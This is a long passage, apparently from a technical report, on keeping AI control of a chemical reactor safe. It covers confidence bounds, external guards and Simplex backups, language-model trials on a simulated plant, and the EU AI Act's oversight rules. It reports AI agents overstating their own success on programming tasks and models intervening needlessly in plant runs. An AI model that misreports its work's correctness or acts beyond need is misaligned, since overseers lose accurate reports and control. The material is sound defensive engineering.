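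The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that the plant might have drawn. With 199 errors, q depends on the two largest, so it can vary a lot by chance. There is a 9 per cent probability that the plant has drawn a set for which the true error rate is above 2 per cent. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) makes this objection to an earlier method, and *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that a guarantee for the set in use is possible. For the reactor, engineers could collect 299 errors and use the largest as the margin. They could then be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is at most 1 per cent, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05.

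### Drift and adaptive methods

Exchangeability no longer holds when the process changes. If prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C and deposits in the cooling jacket make the reactor run on average 1 °C hotter than predicted, the share of temperatures above the 99 per cent bound rises from 1 to 9 per cent.

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed adjusting the permitted error rate after every result:

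α(t+1) = α(t) + γ · (α − err(t))

Here α is the target rate, err(t) is 1 if the last result fell outside its bound and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, one temperature above the bound cuts the reactor's permitted rate from 1 to about 0.5 per cent, which widens the next margin. Each temperature below the bound raises the rate by 0.005 percentage points. Three failures in quick succession make the permitted rate negative and the margin infinite, so the rule blocks every proposal for about eight hours.

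Gibbs and Candès proved that the average error rate approaches the target however the data change. With these settings, its distance from 1 per cent after T proposals is at most 199/T. After the first day, when T is 288, this bound is too loose to be useful to an operator. The formula guarantees an average within one percentage point of the target only after 19,900 proposals, or 69 days. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices with a target of 90 per cent coverage. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed method failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed near its target. A later method, in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), also adapts to the size of the change and bounds the error over shorter periods.

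A larger γ responds faster but makes the margin less steady. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) studied this trade-off in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. With a constant step size, the margin keeps moving even when the process is stable, so the real error rate at any moment may be well above or below the target. They proved that a method can avoid this problem if the permitted distance from the target shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/√T. Their own method uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the running total of errors is about to break the constraint. But all such methods learn from failures, and on the reactor the first failures after a change may already be temperatures above 160 °C.

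The AI system's actions can change the conditions for which its confidence bounds were calibrated. If engineers calibrate the model on data from conventional control at 150 °C and the AI system then runs the reactor at 158 °C, the calibration errors were measured under conditions that no longer apply. Recalibrating changes which setpoints pass, and this changes the data again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in the case of vehicles driving among pedestrians who react to them. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that conformal prediction can in theory be extended to any such feedback. They call the most general case "exceedingly impractical to compute" but derive workable versions for particular kinds of feedback. *Conformal Policy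 Control* (2026) weights calibration cases to account for the system's influence on the data.

### Choosing the best of many actions

An AI system that compares many actions is likely to pick one whose risk it has underestimated. Suppose it considers 100 setpoints, each of which would actually take the reactor to the limit of 160 °C. Each has a 1 per cent chance of passing a 99 per cent bound because of a favourable prediction error. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent, and the AI system will then use a setpoint that passed. Errors for neighbouring setpoints are usually similar, which reduces the effect. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes the general problem that the measured performance of the best-looking candidate is biased upwards and standard bounds no longer apply to it.

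Conformal bounds have the same weakness. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) tested them on intensive care patients selected by their predicted length of stay. For these patients, ordinary conformal intervals missed the true value more often than intended, while intervals calibrated for the selection achieved the intended rate.

How much this matters in a reactor is clearest from a simulation by Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*. Their controller learned from records of 100 start-ups of a polymerisation reactor under conventional control. Every half hour it searched for the action with the highest predicted return, a score for approaching and holding the target temperature and product concentration. Using a Gaussian process, it maximised

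μ − κ · σ

where μ is the predicted return and κ determines how strongly uncertainty counts against an action. With κ = 0, which ignores uncertainty, 13 of 15 start-ups failed. With κ = 3, none did, and the median return was 13,464, compared with an average of 10,414 in the recorded start-ups. Caution therefore did not make performance worse than conventional control.

The bound applied to the return, not the temperature, so it does not certify that the reactor stayed within a safety limit. Chan and colleagues also state that the 99.87 per cent confidence for κ = 3 holds for a single fixed action, whereas their search evaluates several hundred actions and picks the best. The 15 runs without a failure are also limited evidence because, even if they were independent, they would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A second Gaussian process,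 with different smoothness assumptions, also needed κ of at least 3 to stay near its data, and then settled 2 °C away from the target temperature.

The simplest remedy is a stricter bound for every candidate setpoint. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent for 100 setpoints, each needs a 99.99 per cent bound, which on the reactor means giving up the same 1.4 °C as before. Zrnic and Fithian's correction adapts to the strength of the selection effect, so it is less conservative. A plant could also check the chosen setpoint with a second model that took no part in the choice. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, the selection does not bias them.

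### Safe Bayesian optimisation

The acceptance rule prevents an AI system from trying actions it has little data on, including good ones. Safe Bayesian optimisation lets the system learn about these actions gradually. It starts from a few settings that engineers know to be safe and fits a Gaussian process to the results. It then tries only settings whose confidence bound stays within the limit. Each result narrows the bounds nearby, so more settings become permissible. On the reactor, the algorithm might begin with coolant at 117 °C and then try 118 °C, and that result might bring the bound for 119 °C within the limit.

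*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that all the settings its algorithm tries are safe with high probability, provided that the starting settings are safe, the measurement noise rarely produces extreme values, and the unknown function is smooth to a known degree. The RKHS norm measures this smoothness and is larger for functions that vary more sharply. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that a bound on this norm that is too high makes the algorithm needlessly cautious, while one that is too low may make the algorithm unsafe.

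Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, object that practice does not meet these conditions. To their knowledge, all earlier implementations of the most popular algorithm, SafeOpt, replaced the proven margin with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, and so lost the guarantee. They also argue that engineers currently cannot derive the norm from what they know about a plant. In their numerical experiments, both shortcuts led to violations.

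An alternative method bases safety only on the steepest possible response and the largest possible measurement error. Suppose a reactor warms by at most 2 °C for each degree of coolant temperature, and its thermometer is accurate to 0.5 °C. If the thermometer reads 154 °C with coolant at 118 °C, the reactor's true temperature is at most 154.5 °C. The coolant can then rise by (160 − 154.5) / 2 = 2.75 °C without breaking the 160 °C limit. An engineer can check the two bounds, which makes the method more credible than one that depends on an RKHS norm. But close to a runaway reaction, where an error matters most, the response can become much steeper than 2 °C per degree, and the calculation would then be wrong.

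Other researchers estimate the norm from data, as in *PACSBO*, or accept a small rate of violations. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) lets the user set this rate. Accepting violations is more suitable when they would put a product out of specification than when they could burst a vessel. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites an industrial study in which safe Bayesian optimisation reduced violations by about 80 per cent, but did not eliminate them, when tuning equipment that separates isotopes.

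### Refusal and referral

When the rule refuses a proposal, the plant can keep the old setpoint, hand over to the fallback controller or refer the decision to the operator. How often it should do so depends on costs. The engineer C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters, derived the optimal rule. If an error costs M and a refusal costs R, the system should refuse whenever

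P(error) > R / M

If taking the reactor over 160 °C is 10,000 times as bad as losing five minutes of yield, the AI system should refuse any setpoint with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding that temperature, which means requiring a 99.99 per cent bound. If it were 100 times as bad, a 99 per cent bound would be enough.

Stricter refusal means fewer errors, but the AI system also handles fewer cases. If 90 per cent of the reactor's proposals have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, 9 per cent have a 3 in 10,000 chance, and the remaining 1 per cent have a 64 in 10,000 chance, the average is again 1 in 10,000.

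| The AI system refuses | Share of cases it handles | Refusals a day | Dangerous proposals accepted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100 per cent | 0 | 10.5 |
| the riskiest 1 per cent | 99 per cent | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| the riskiest 10 per cent | 90 per cent | 29 | 0.9 |

The first few refusals bring most of the benefit. By Chow's rule, the plant should refuse the riskiest 1 per cent if M is 1,000 times R, and the riskiest 10 per cent if it is 10,000 times R.

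Referring a case to an operator is less effective than refusing it, because the operator may approve it. If operators catch 57 per cent of dangerous proposals, as the students in the life-support simulation did, referring the riskiest 1 per cent lets through 2.9 more dangerous proposals a year than refusing them would, for a total of 6.7. With a catch rate c, referral is worthwhile only when P(error) exceeds R / (c · M). On the reactor, the cautious fallback setpoint is therefore the better default, and the operator can decide when to depart from it.

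The calculation requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that among proposals with a stated risk of 1 in 100, one in 100 should turn out to be dangerous. The stated risks must also differ between safe and dangerous proposals, a property called discrimination. An AI system that assigned every proposal the true average risk of 1 in 10,000 would be perfectly calibrated, but its stated risks could not be used to decide which proposals to refer.

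### Stated confidence of language models

Language models can state a percentage confidence with each answer, which a referral rule could use. In a preregistered study of 11 models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found an average stated confidence of 88 per cent and an accuracy of 79 per cent. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they estimated a person's age at death. Their average confidence that the estimate was within a year was 34 per cent, but the true probability was under 10 per cent. Models trained to reason step by step were much better calibrated on this test, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others. Overconfidence on hard cases is the worst pattern for a referral rule, because those cases most need a second look.

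ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored them with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25 per cent would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The two best scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a single human volunteer. The most accurate model was not the one with the best score, and newer models were not always better. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a poor score does not by itself prove poor calibration.

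Agents that carry out long tasks are worse at judging whether their own outputs are correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and then estimate whether the finished solutions were correct.

| Model | Average estimated success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73 per cent | 35 per cent |
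| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61 per cent | 27 per cent |

Instructing the models to look for errors before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence but did not remove it. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple statistical correction of the estimates worked better, reducing the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but it did not help to tell good solutions from bad ones. Given one correct and one wrong solution, the model rated the correct one higher only about 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Kaddour and colleagues warn that sending only low-confidence work to human reviewers becomes dangerous in this situation. Newer models have since replaced all three, and plant control is a different task, so the figures are a reason to test a model's confidence before using it, not an estimate of how a current model would perform.

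The models may contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), their internal activity includes a well-calibrated signal of accuracy that is almost unrelated to the confidence they express. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that internal signals predicted an agent's success better than its output probabilities did in all nine settings tested. Customers of commercial models usually cannot access these internal signals. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) instead trained a small separate model on confidence signals from throughout an agent's work, which gave better estimates than the methods they compared it with.

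If a language model proposes a setpoint for the reactor, engineers can predict its effect with a separate temperature model and set the margin from that model's logged errors, as in the conformal procedure. They then do not need to rely on the language model's stated confidence.

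## Limits, checks and backup controllers outside the AI system

A plant can also restrict the effect of a wrong output on the process without estimating how likely the output is to be wrong. It does this with fixed limits, validators and backup controllers outside the AI system, called guards here. A guard works the same way whether a neural network, a language model or a person chose the setpoint, and it acts without needing an operator's attention.

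### Limits and permitted actions

The simplest guard is a fixed range. Suppose the coolant setpoint of the imaginary reactor must stay between 110 and 124 °C and the AI system proposes 132 °C. The guard can clamp the proposal to the nearest permitted value, 124 °C, or reject it and keep the old setpoint. Clamping is reasonable for a small overshoot. But if a software fault produced the 132 °C, clamping still acts on a faulty output and gives the reactor its hottest permitted setpoint.

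A fixed range has to suit the worst conditions. If the most reactive raw material needs coolant at 117 °C or below, an upper limit of 124 °C does not protect the reactor while it processes that material, and a limit of 117 °C reduces yield on all other batches. A rate limit gives more time to respond, since at 0.5 °C per proposal the AI system takes an hour to move the coolant from 118 to 124 °C.

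A list of permitted actions limits which actions an AI system can take, as well as their size. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, gave language models such a list for a simulated chemical plant. A model could change one of nine setpoints, switch on either of two protective functions that engineers had built in advance, start one of four tested procedures (such as cutting production by 25 per cent), do nothing, or order a shutdown. It could not move a valve directly, because the interface had no command for it. Such a list is safer than a check for forbidden commands, which can miss one. However, the model cannot use a remedy that the engineers left off the list.

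### Checking an action by simulation

A permitted action can still be wrong for present conditions, so a validator can simulate its effects before the plant carries it out. Alhazmi's validator first checks the range, the size of the step, the time since the last change to the same setpoint and the number of actions already taken. For setpoint changes and protective functions, it then simulates the next six hours twice, once with the proposed action and once without it. It vetoes the action if

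- the plant would trip with the action but not without it,
- the plant would trip more than six minutes earlier with the action, or
- the action would push a pressure or temperature margin further below its required minimum than doing nothing would.

The second simulation matters in an emergency. Suppose the reactor is 20 minutes from a trip, and extra cooling would delay the trip to 40 minutes but not prevent it. A validator that rejected every action followed by a trip would block the extra cooling, while one that compares the action with doing nothing would allow it.

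### The nearest safe action

A safety filter changes an unsafe output as little as possible instead of refusing it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the usual method, which solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise (u − u_AI)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

Here u_AI is the AI system's output, u is the value the filter sends, and h is the distance to the limit, in this case 160 °C minus the reactor temperature. The condition on the right, called a control-barrier condition, allows the temperature to approach the limit only at a speed proportional to the distance left, so its rise has to slow as it gets closer and stop at the limit.

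Suppose coolant at 118 °C keeps the reactor's temperature steady, each degree above that raises it by 0.1 °C a minute, and α is 0.05 per minute. The AI system proposes setting the coolant to 122 °C.

| Reactor temperature | Fastest permitted rise | Warmest permitted coolant | Setpoint the filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 °C | 0.5 °C a minute | 123 °C | 122 °C (unchanged) |
| 158 °C | 0.1 °C a minute | 119 °C | 119 °C |
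| 160 °C | none | 118 °C | 118 °C |

The guarantee holds only if some available action always satisfies the condition. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall yet but cannot avoid it. A reactor at 155 °C and heating fast can be in more danger than one that is steady at 159 °C, so h has to take the rate of heating into account. Changing the coolant setpoint affects the reactor only after a delay, because the coolant has to change temperature first. The simple condition assumes that an action changes the rate of heating immediately, so engineers need a more complicated version when there is a delay.

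### Switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex design pairs an unproven, high-performance controller with a proven backup and a decision module that chooses between them. A state is recoverable if the backup can keep the process within its limits from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common switching rule. Engineers shrink the set of recoverable states by the most the process can change between two checks, and the decision module switches to the backup as soon as the process leaves this smaller set.

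On the reactor, suppose full cooling takes two minutes to work and the temperature T keeps rising at its present rate r until then. The temperature would peak at T + 2r. If this sum can grow by at most 1 °C between checks, the module has to switch when

T + 2r > 159 °C

The AI keeps control of a reactor that is steady at 158.5 °C. If the reactor is heating by 2 °C a minute, the backup controller takes over just above 155 °C, five minutes before the 165 °C alarm would alert the operator.

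The backup can perform less well than the AI system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, meaning that the AI system proposes actions but its authority to affect the process depends on the guard. According to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the hard part is designing the switching rule. Switching too late leaves the backup too little time to act, while switching too readily gives up much of the benefit of the AI system.

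In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that can return control to a neural controller and retrain it during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the backup's planned actions while it runs, so the backup doesn't have to be proven safe in advance. If the backup fails to find a new safe plan, the system can follow the last plan that passed. Even a neural network can therefore serve as the backup, but the safety of the plant then depends on the model that predicts the result of each plan.

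The F-16 fighter has a Simplex system that prevents collisions with the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed three times for him to recover. The system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It overrode a person rather than an AI system, but a guard can work without information about which of the two it is overriding.

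The collision-avoidance system's developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. The system therefore waits until the last 1.5 seconds in which it can still save the aircraft, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted. Waiting reduces needless interventions but leaves little room for error in the prediction.

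### Language models on the Tennessee Eastman plant

Alhazmi, of the chemical company SABIC, tested language models on the Tennessee Eastman simulation. The models supervised a basic control system, in which PI controllers (PID without the derivative term) held the plant at its setpoints. The software called a model when an alarm sounded and at least every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run. It gave the model a summary of trends, margins and alarms, and the model could test an action in a simulator before proposing it.

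The test had 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise. In five scenarios, basic control alone could handle the disturbance. In another five, basic control always let the reactor pressure reach the trip level. The remaining three required a larger change in product mix than basic control could follow. A run counted as a success if the plant stayed within its hard limits for 48 hours without shutting down.

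| Controller | Successful runs of 39 | Proposals rejected by fixed checks | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 | – | – |
| Reference controller built by engineers | 39 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 3 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 10 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 27 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 13 | $0.07 |

The difference between 39 and 24 overstates the models' advantage. Basic control failed because Alhazmi had switched off two protective functions, and the models' list of permitted actions let them switch these functions back on. The reference controller, which had both on from the start, also succeeded in all 39 runs. So did a fixed table of rules that responded to alarms, using the same list of permitted actions and the same validator as the models. In the scenarios where basic control tripped, Claude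 Sonnet-5 at high effort kept slightly further from the pressure limit than the reference controller but fed the plant about 19 per cent less of a reactant.

The same model named the right fault in all 15 runs where basic control had tripped, compared with 2 of 15 for the rule table. A run counted as correct if any of the model's successive diagnoses was right, and the model's final diagnoses were less accurate. A correct diagnosis would be most useful for a fault without a prepared remedy, but the test included no such fault.

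Alhazmi repeated the 39 runs with Claude Sonnet-5 at high effort, first without the validator's simulation check and then without any of its checks. The plant stayed within its limits every time, as it had with the full validator, so the model's success did not depend on the validator filtering out bad proposals. However, the list of permitted actions stayed in place, so the experiment does not show that the model would be safe with direct access to the valves. It also shows little about how well the validator protects a plant, because this model made almost no proposals that needed to be stopped. Alhazmi did not repeat the experiment with GLM-5.2, whose proposals the fixed checks had rejected nine times as often.

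Three of the 156 runs with a language model ended in a trip. In one, Claude Sonnet-5 at low effort mistook an imbalance in the raw materials for a sticking valve. In another, GLM-5.2 intervened against a disturbance that would have passed by itself, and its corrections drained a vessel. In the third, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the fault correctly and switched on the right protective function, but then changed its diagnosis and corrected for a feed failure that had not happened.

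Both GLM-5.2 failures developed over a series of actions that the validator had accepted one by one. The validator's simulation covers six hours and does not include the actual disturbance, so each step can pass the check while the plant slowly moves towards a trip. Limits on step size, waiting time and the number of actions did not prevent this either. Alhazmi concludes that a validator should check how the whole process develops as well as single actions.

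The models also intervened in 42 of the 60 runs where basic control needed no help. Only one of these interventions led to a trip, but in a real plant each would disturb production and give the operator something new to understand.

With no failures in 39 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. It could be higher, because this calculation assumes independent runs and these repeated 13 scenarios. The study took place entirely in simulation, without faulty sensors. It also had no human operators for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models handle such situations better than people do.

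### Five layers of safeguards on polymer lines

*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes five layers of safeguards for an AI control system that has run since 2023 on ten production lines processing polymers for the car industry. Gu, Cook and their colleagues all work for Liveline Technologies, which developed the system. Each product has one neural network that predicts the process and another that learned to choose setpoints by practising on the first.

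| Layer | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A PID controller runs in parallel and takes over if the AI system is unavailable, sends an out-of-range setpoint or an operator overrides it | during production |
| 2 | A retrained model has to outperform the current one and meet fixed thresholds | before deployment |
| 3 | The scoring penalises models whose setpoints differ from those in use | before deployment |
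| 4 | Unsuitable data, 8 to 12 per cent of the total, are excluded | before training |
| 5 | Failed data messages, about 2 per cent, are set aside and sent again | in the data system |

Only the first of the five layers can stop a bad setpoint during production. If the setpoint is within range but wrong for the current material, an operator has to notice it. The other four layers make bad models and bad data less common.

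The parallel controller is the strongest part of the design. It is always running, and the bumpless transfer described earlier lets it take over at any moment. Gu and colleagues report that it has taken over without stopping production, both while models were being changed and during an early deployment when the AI system's setpoints went beyond what operators were comfortable with.

Gu and colleagues' main results concern product quality, measured by C_pk, the distance from the average to the nearest specification limit divided by three standard deviations. C_pk averaged 2.63 without control, 3.05 with a well-tuned PID controller and 3.37 to 3.81 with the AI system. The improvement of 28 to 45 per cent in their abstract is relative to no control. The improvement over PID control was 10 to 25 per cent. The values for no control came from the company's own prediction model.

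Gu and colleagues also report no safety incidents attributed to the AI system. They do not give the hours of operation or the number of incidents under conventional control, so this record cannot be used to estimate risk. All figures come from the company's internal dashboards, without an outside audit.

The paper's one figure on how operators responded comes from a factory where Liveline removed the third layer for six months. Operators there overrode 23 per cent of the models, although these had passed every accuracy test. The sample was 15 models, and 23 per cent of 15 is not a whole number, so the percentage must have another basis, which the paper does not explain. The third layer makes such conflicts less likely by keeping the AI system's setpoints close to existing practice and so more familiar to operators, but it would also preserve any unsafe habits.

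### The case for certifying the guard

Proving that a learned controller is safe is difficult, and the proof may no longer hold after the next update. Hobbs and colleagues argue for verifying the guard instead. The guard only has to keep the process within limits, so it can be much simpler than the AI system, which also has to run the process well. A more complex AI system does not make the guard harder to verify, and engineers do not have to verify the guard again when the AI system changes. At Liveline, where each product goes through about 13 retraining cycles a year, certifying every new model separately would be impractical.

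Testing the AI system alone would also take too long. The reactor's AI system would have to make about 30,000 proposals without a dangerous one, which takes 104 days, to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are dangerous. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take 28 years, and the count would start again after every retraining. A guard that stops 99 per cent of dangerous proposals also cuts the rate that gets through a hundredfold, and engineers can test it on thousands of artificial dangerous proposals within days.

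Aviation has begun to accept this approach. The standards body ASTM has published a standard for guards on unmanned aircraft, based on the Simplex design. A second version allows other kinds of filter. The Japanese guidelines for refineries and chemical plants follow similar reasoning when they require established software methods for assessing the external safety mechanism.

The guard itself can contain errors, and Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" Supporters of Simplex answer with simple switching rules and backup actions that engineers have planned in advance, so that they can verify each part separately. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that a guard does not replace some confidence in the AI system. If the AI system often proposes dangerous actions, the plant depends on the guard every day, and any gap in the guard will soon cause harm.

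### What a guard can miss

Suppose 5 per cent of the reactor's 10.5 dangerous proposals a year involve something the guard cannot recognise. About one dangerous proposal would then get through every two years, even if the guard caught all the others. More testing against known dangers would not improve this figure.

Some of these dangers are missing from the specification. A guard that enforces only the 160 °C limit does not detect overcooling. If the AI system kept the coolant at 110 °C while the feed continued, every check would pass while unreacted material built up. Hobbs and colleagues quote the view that specification is "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems. Adding a second limit can create a conflict, because preventing overheating may require more cooling, while preventing a buildup of unreacted material requires less. Separate guards that enforce the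 more urgent limit first may violate the other. A combined guard can look for an action that satisfies both, but it costs more to build and verify.

The guard's model of the process can also be wrong. In the filter example, coolant at 118 °C held the reactor steady. If a new batch of raw material gives off more heat and needs coolant at 116 °C, the filter still works as designed, but an AI system that keeps requesting more heat can take the reactor to 164 °C, which is 4 °C over the limit and 1 °C below the alarm. Engineers can allow for an error of up to 2 °C by lowering every permitted coolant temperature by that amount, but this reduces yield on normal batches and is not enough if the error is 3 °C. The probabilistic bounds described earlier can help them choose the allowance, but those bounds also depend on past data.

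A faulty thermometer can send wrong readings to the validator, the filter and the Simplex module at once, as well as to the operator. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), written by safety staff at the oil company Equinor, states the general principle that technical safety barriers should be as independent as practicable from other systems and barriers. A guard that runs on its own computer but uses the AI system's thermometer is only partly independent.

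The guard also needs a rule for what to do when it detects a sensor failure. The F-16 system stays inactive if a supporting system has failed, because a wrong position reading could otherwise make it fly the aircraft into the ground. That is sensible with an alert pilot on board, but on the reactor, a guard failure should end AI control, as with the input monitor.

### Whether an operator is still needed

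Alhazmi presents his results as "run-time abnormal situation management without a human in the loop". Ringstad and colleagues criticise companies for the opposite, relying too much on a person as the last barrier and assuming that effective oversight is possible. The evidence on automation bias and late intervention supports their criticism.

The case for replacing the operator in routine approval is good. A validator can check 288 proposals a day without tiring, and a Simplex module can act minutes before an alarm sounds. There is little reason to expect an operator with one minute per proposal to do better with a danger that engineers have specified and can measure independently.

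The Tennessee Eastman study does not justify removing people from abnormal situations, which is a much larger step. In that study, every scenario had a prepared remedy, every sensor worked, and a fixed rule table was enough to keep the plant running. Alhazmi himself writes that an operator's familiarity with a plant is most valuable when the plant behaves differently from its model, which is also when a validator's simulation is least reliable. Liveline's factories still have operators who can override the AI system, so their record is not evidence for running without operators.

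Guards can give the operator more time. Once a Simplex module has handed an overheating reactor to a fallback controller that suits the present batch, the operator no longer has to diagnose the fault before the reactor trips. They can compare independent sensors, take a sample of the raw material and call an engineer before deciding whether to return control to the AI system.

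## What rules require and how much protection each control may claim

Even where a guard could do all the routine checking, the law may require a plant to keep a person who can overrule and stop the AI system. Engineers also have to estimate how many accidents that person will prevent, because the estimate determines how reliable the safety trip has to be.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a binding regulation. Companies that breach their duties on high-risk systems face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

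- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- intervene or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the company that uses it. Article 26 requires that company to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

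Article 14 therefore requires that an operator be able to override and interrupt the AI system, but not that an operator approve its actions beforehand. An AI system could control the imaginary reactor directly and still comply, as long as an operator could monitor and stop it. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for biometric identification.

The wording on the stop button refers to the AI system rather than the process, so it doesn't rule out a program that shuts down cleanly but leaves the reactor with a dangerous setpoint. But the article also requires that oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks to health and safety, so a plant should read "safe state" as including a fallback controller that takes over.

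The AI Act's duty on automation bias is limited, since providers only have to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. In the life-support simulation, many students accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning to check every one. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for focusing on providers without adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), there is also no clear standard yet for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own bias. An inspector can test a stop button quickly, but testing whether an operator notices one wrong proposal among thousands would require a measure such as the share of deliberately inserted errors the operator catches. The Act does not require anyone to measure this.

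### Which plants the Act covers

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on this list, so the AI system on the imaginary reactor could be high-risk only if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as pressure equipment.

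The high-risk category is narrow even for infrastructure. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on draft Commission guidelines, explains that for a system to count as high-risk, the company using it must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same AI system can therefore be high-risk in one waterworks but not in another.

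"Safety component" is harder to define. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, safety components directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". The draft guidelines exclude AI systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost. On this reading, an AI system that runs a power station's cooling to save energy might not count as a safety component, but one that monitors the station's protective functions would.

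The general definition, however, also covers components whose failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property, according to the amended wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that systems which only assist users or optimise performance are not automatically safety components if their failure creates no such risk. A system that could overheat a reactor by choosing a wrong setpoint does not fit that exception, whatever its purpose. Until the Commission finalises its guidelines or a court decides, owners cannot be sure whether such systems are safety components.

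The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* draw fine distinctions. An AI system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but one that analyses traffic without triggering changes is not. The same anomaly detector in the same power grid control room could be classified either way. It is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but not if operators check the anomalies and use them as extra information for their decisions.

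In another example, an AI system warns grid operators of impending outages. The Commission considers this system outside the category partly because a false warning does not itself cause an outage. This reasoning does not cover missed warnings, although the mammography readers described earlier found far fewer cancers when their AI tool failed to flag them.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them. It entered into force six days before that date. The new dates below come from White & Case and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

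| Date | Systems that must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | high-risk uses on the Act's list, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | safety components of products under EU safety law |
| August 2030 | high-risk systems already in use by public authorities |

According to McCann FitzGerald, other infrastructure systems in use before December 2027 remain exempt unless their design changes significantly. A plant that retrains its AI system every month will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

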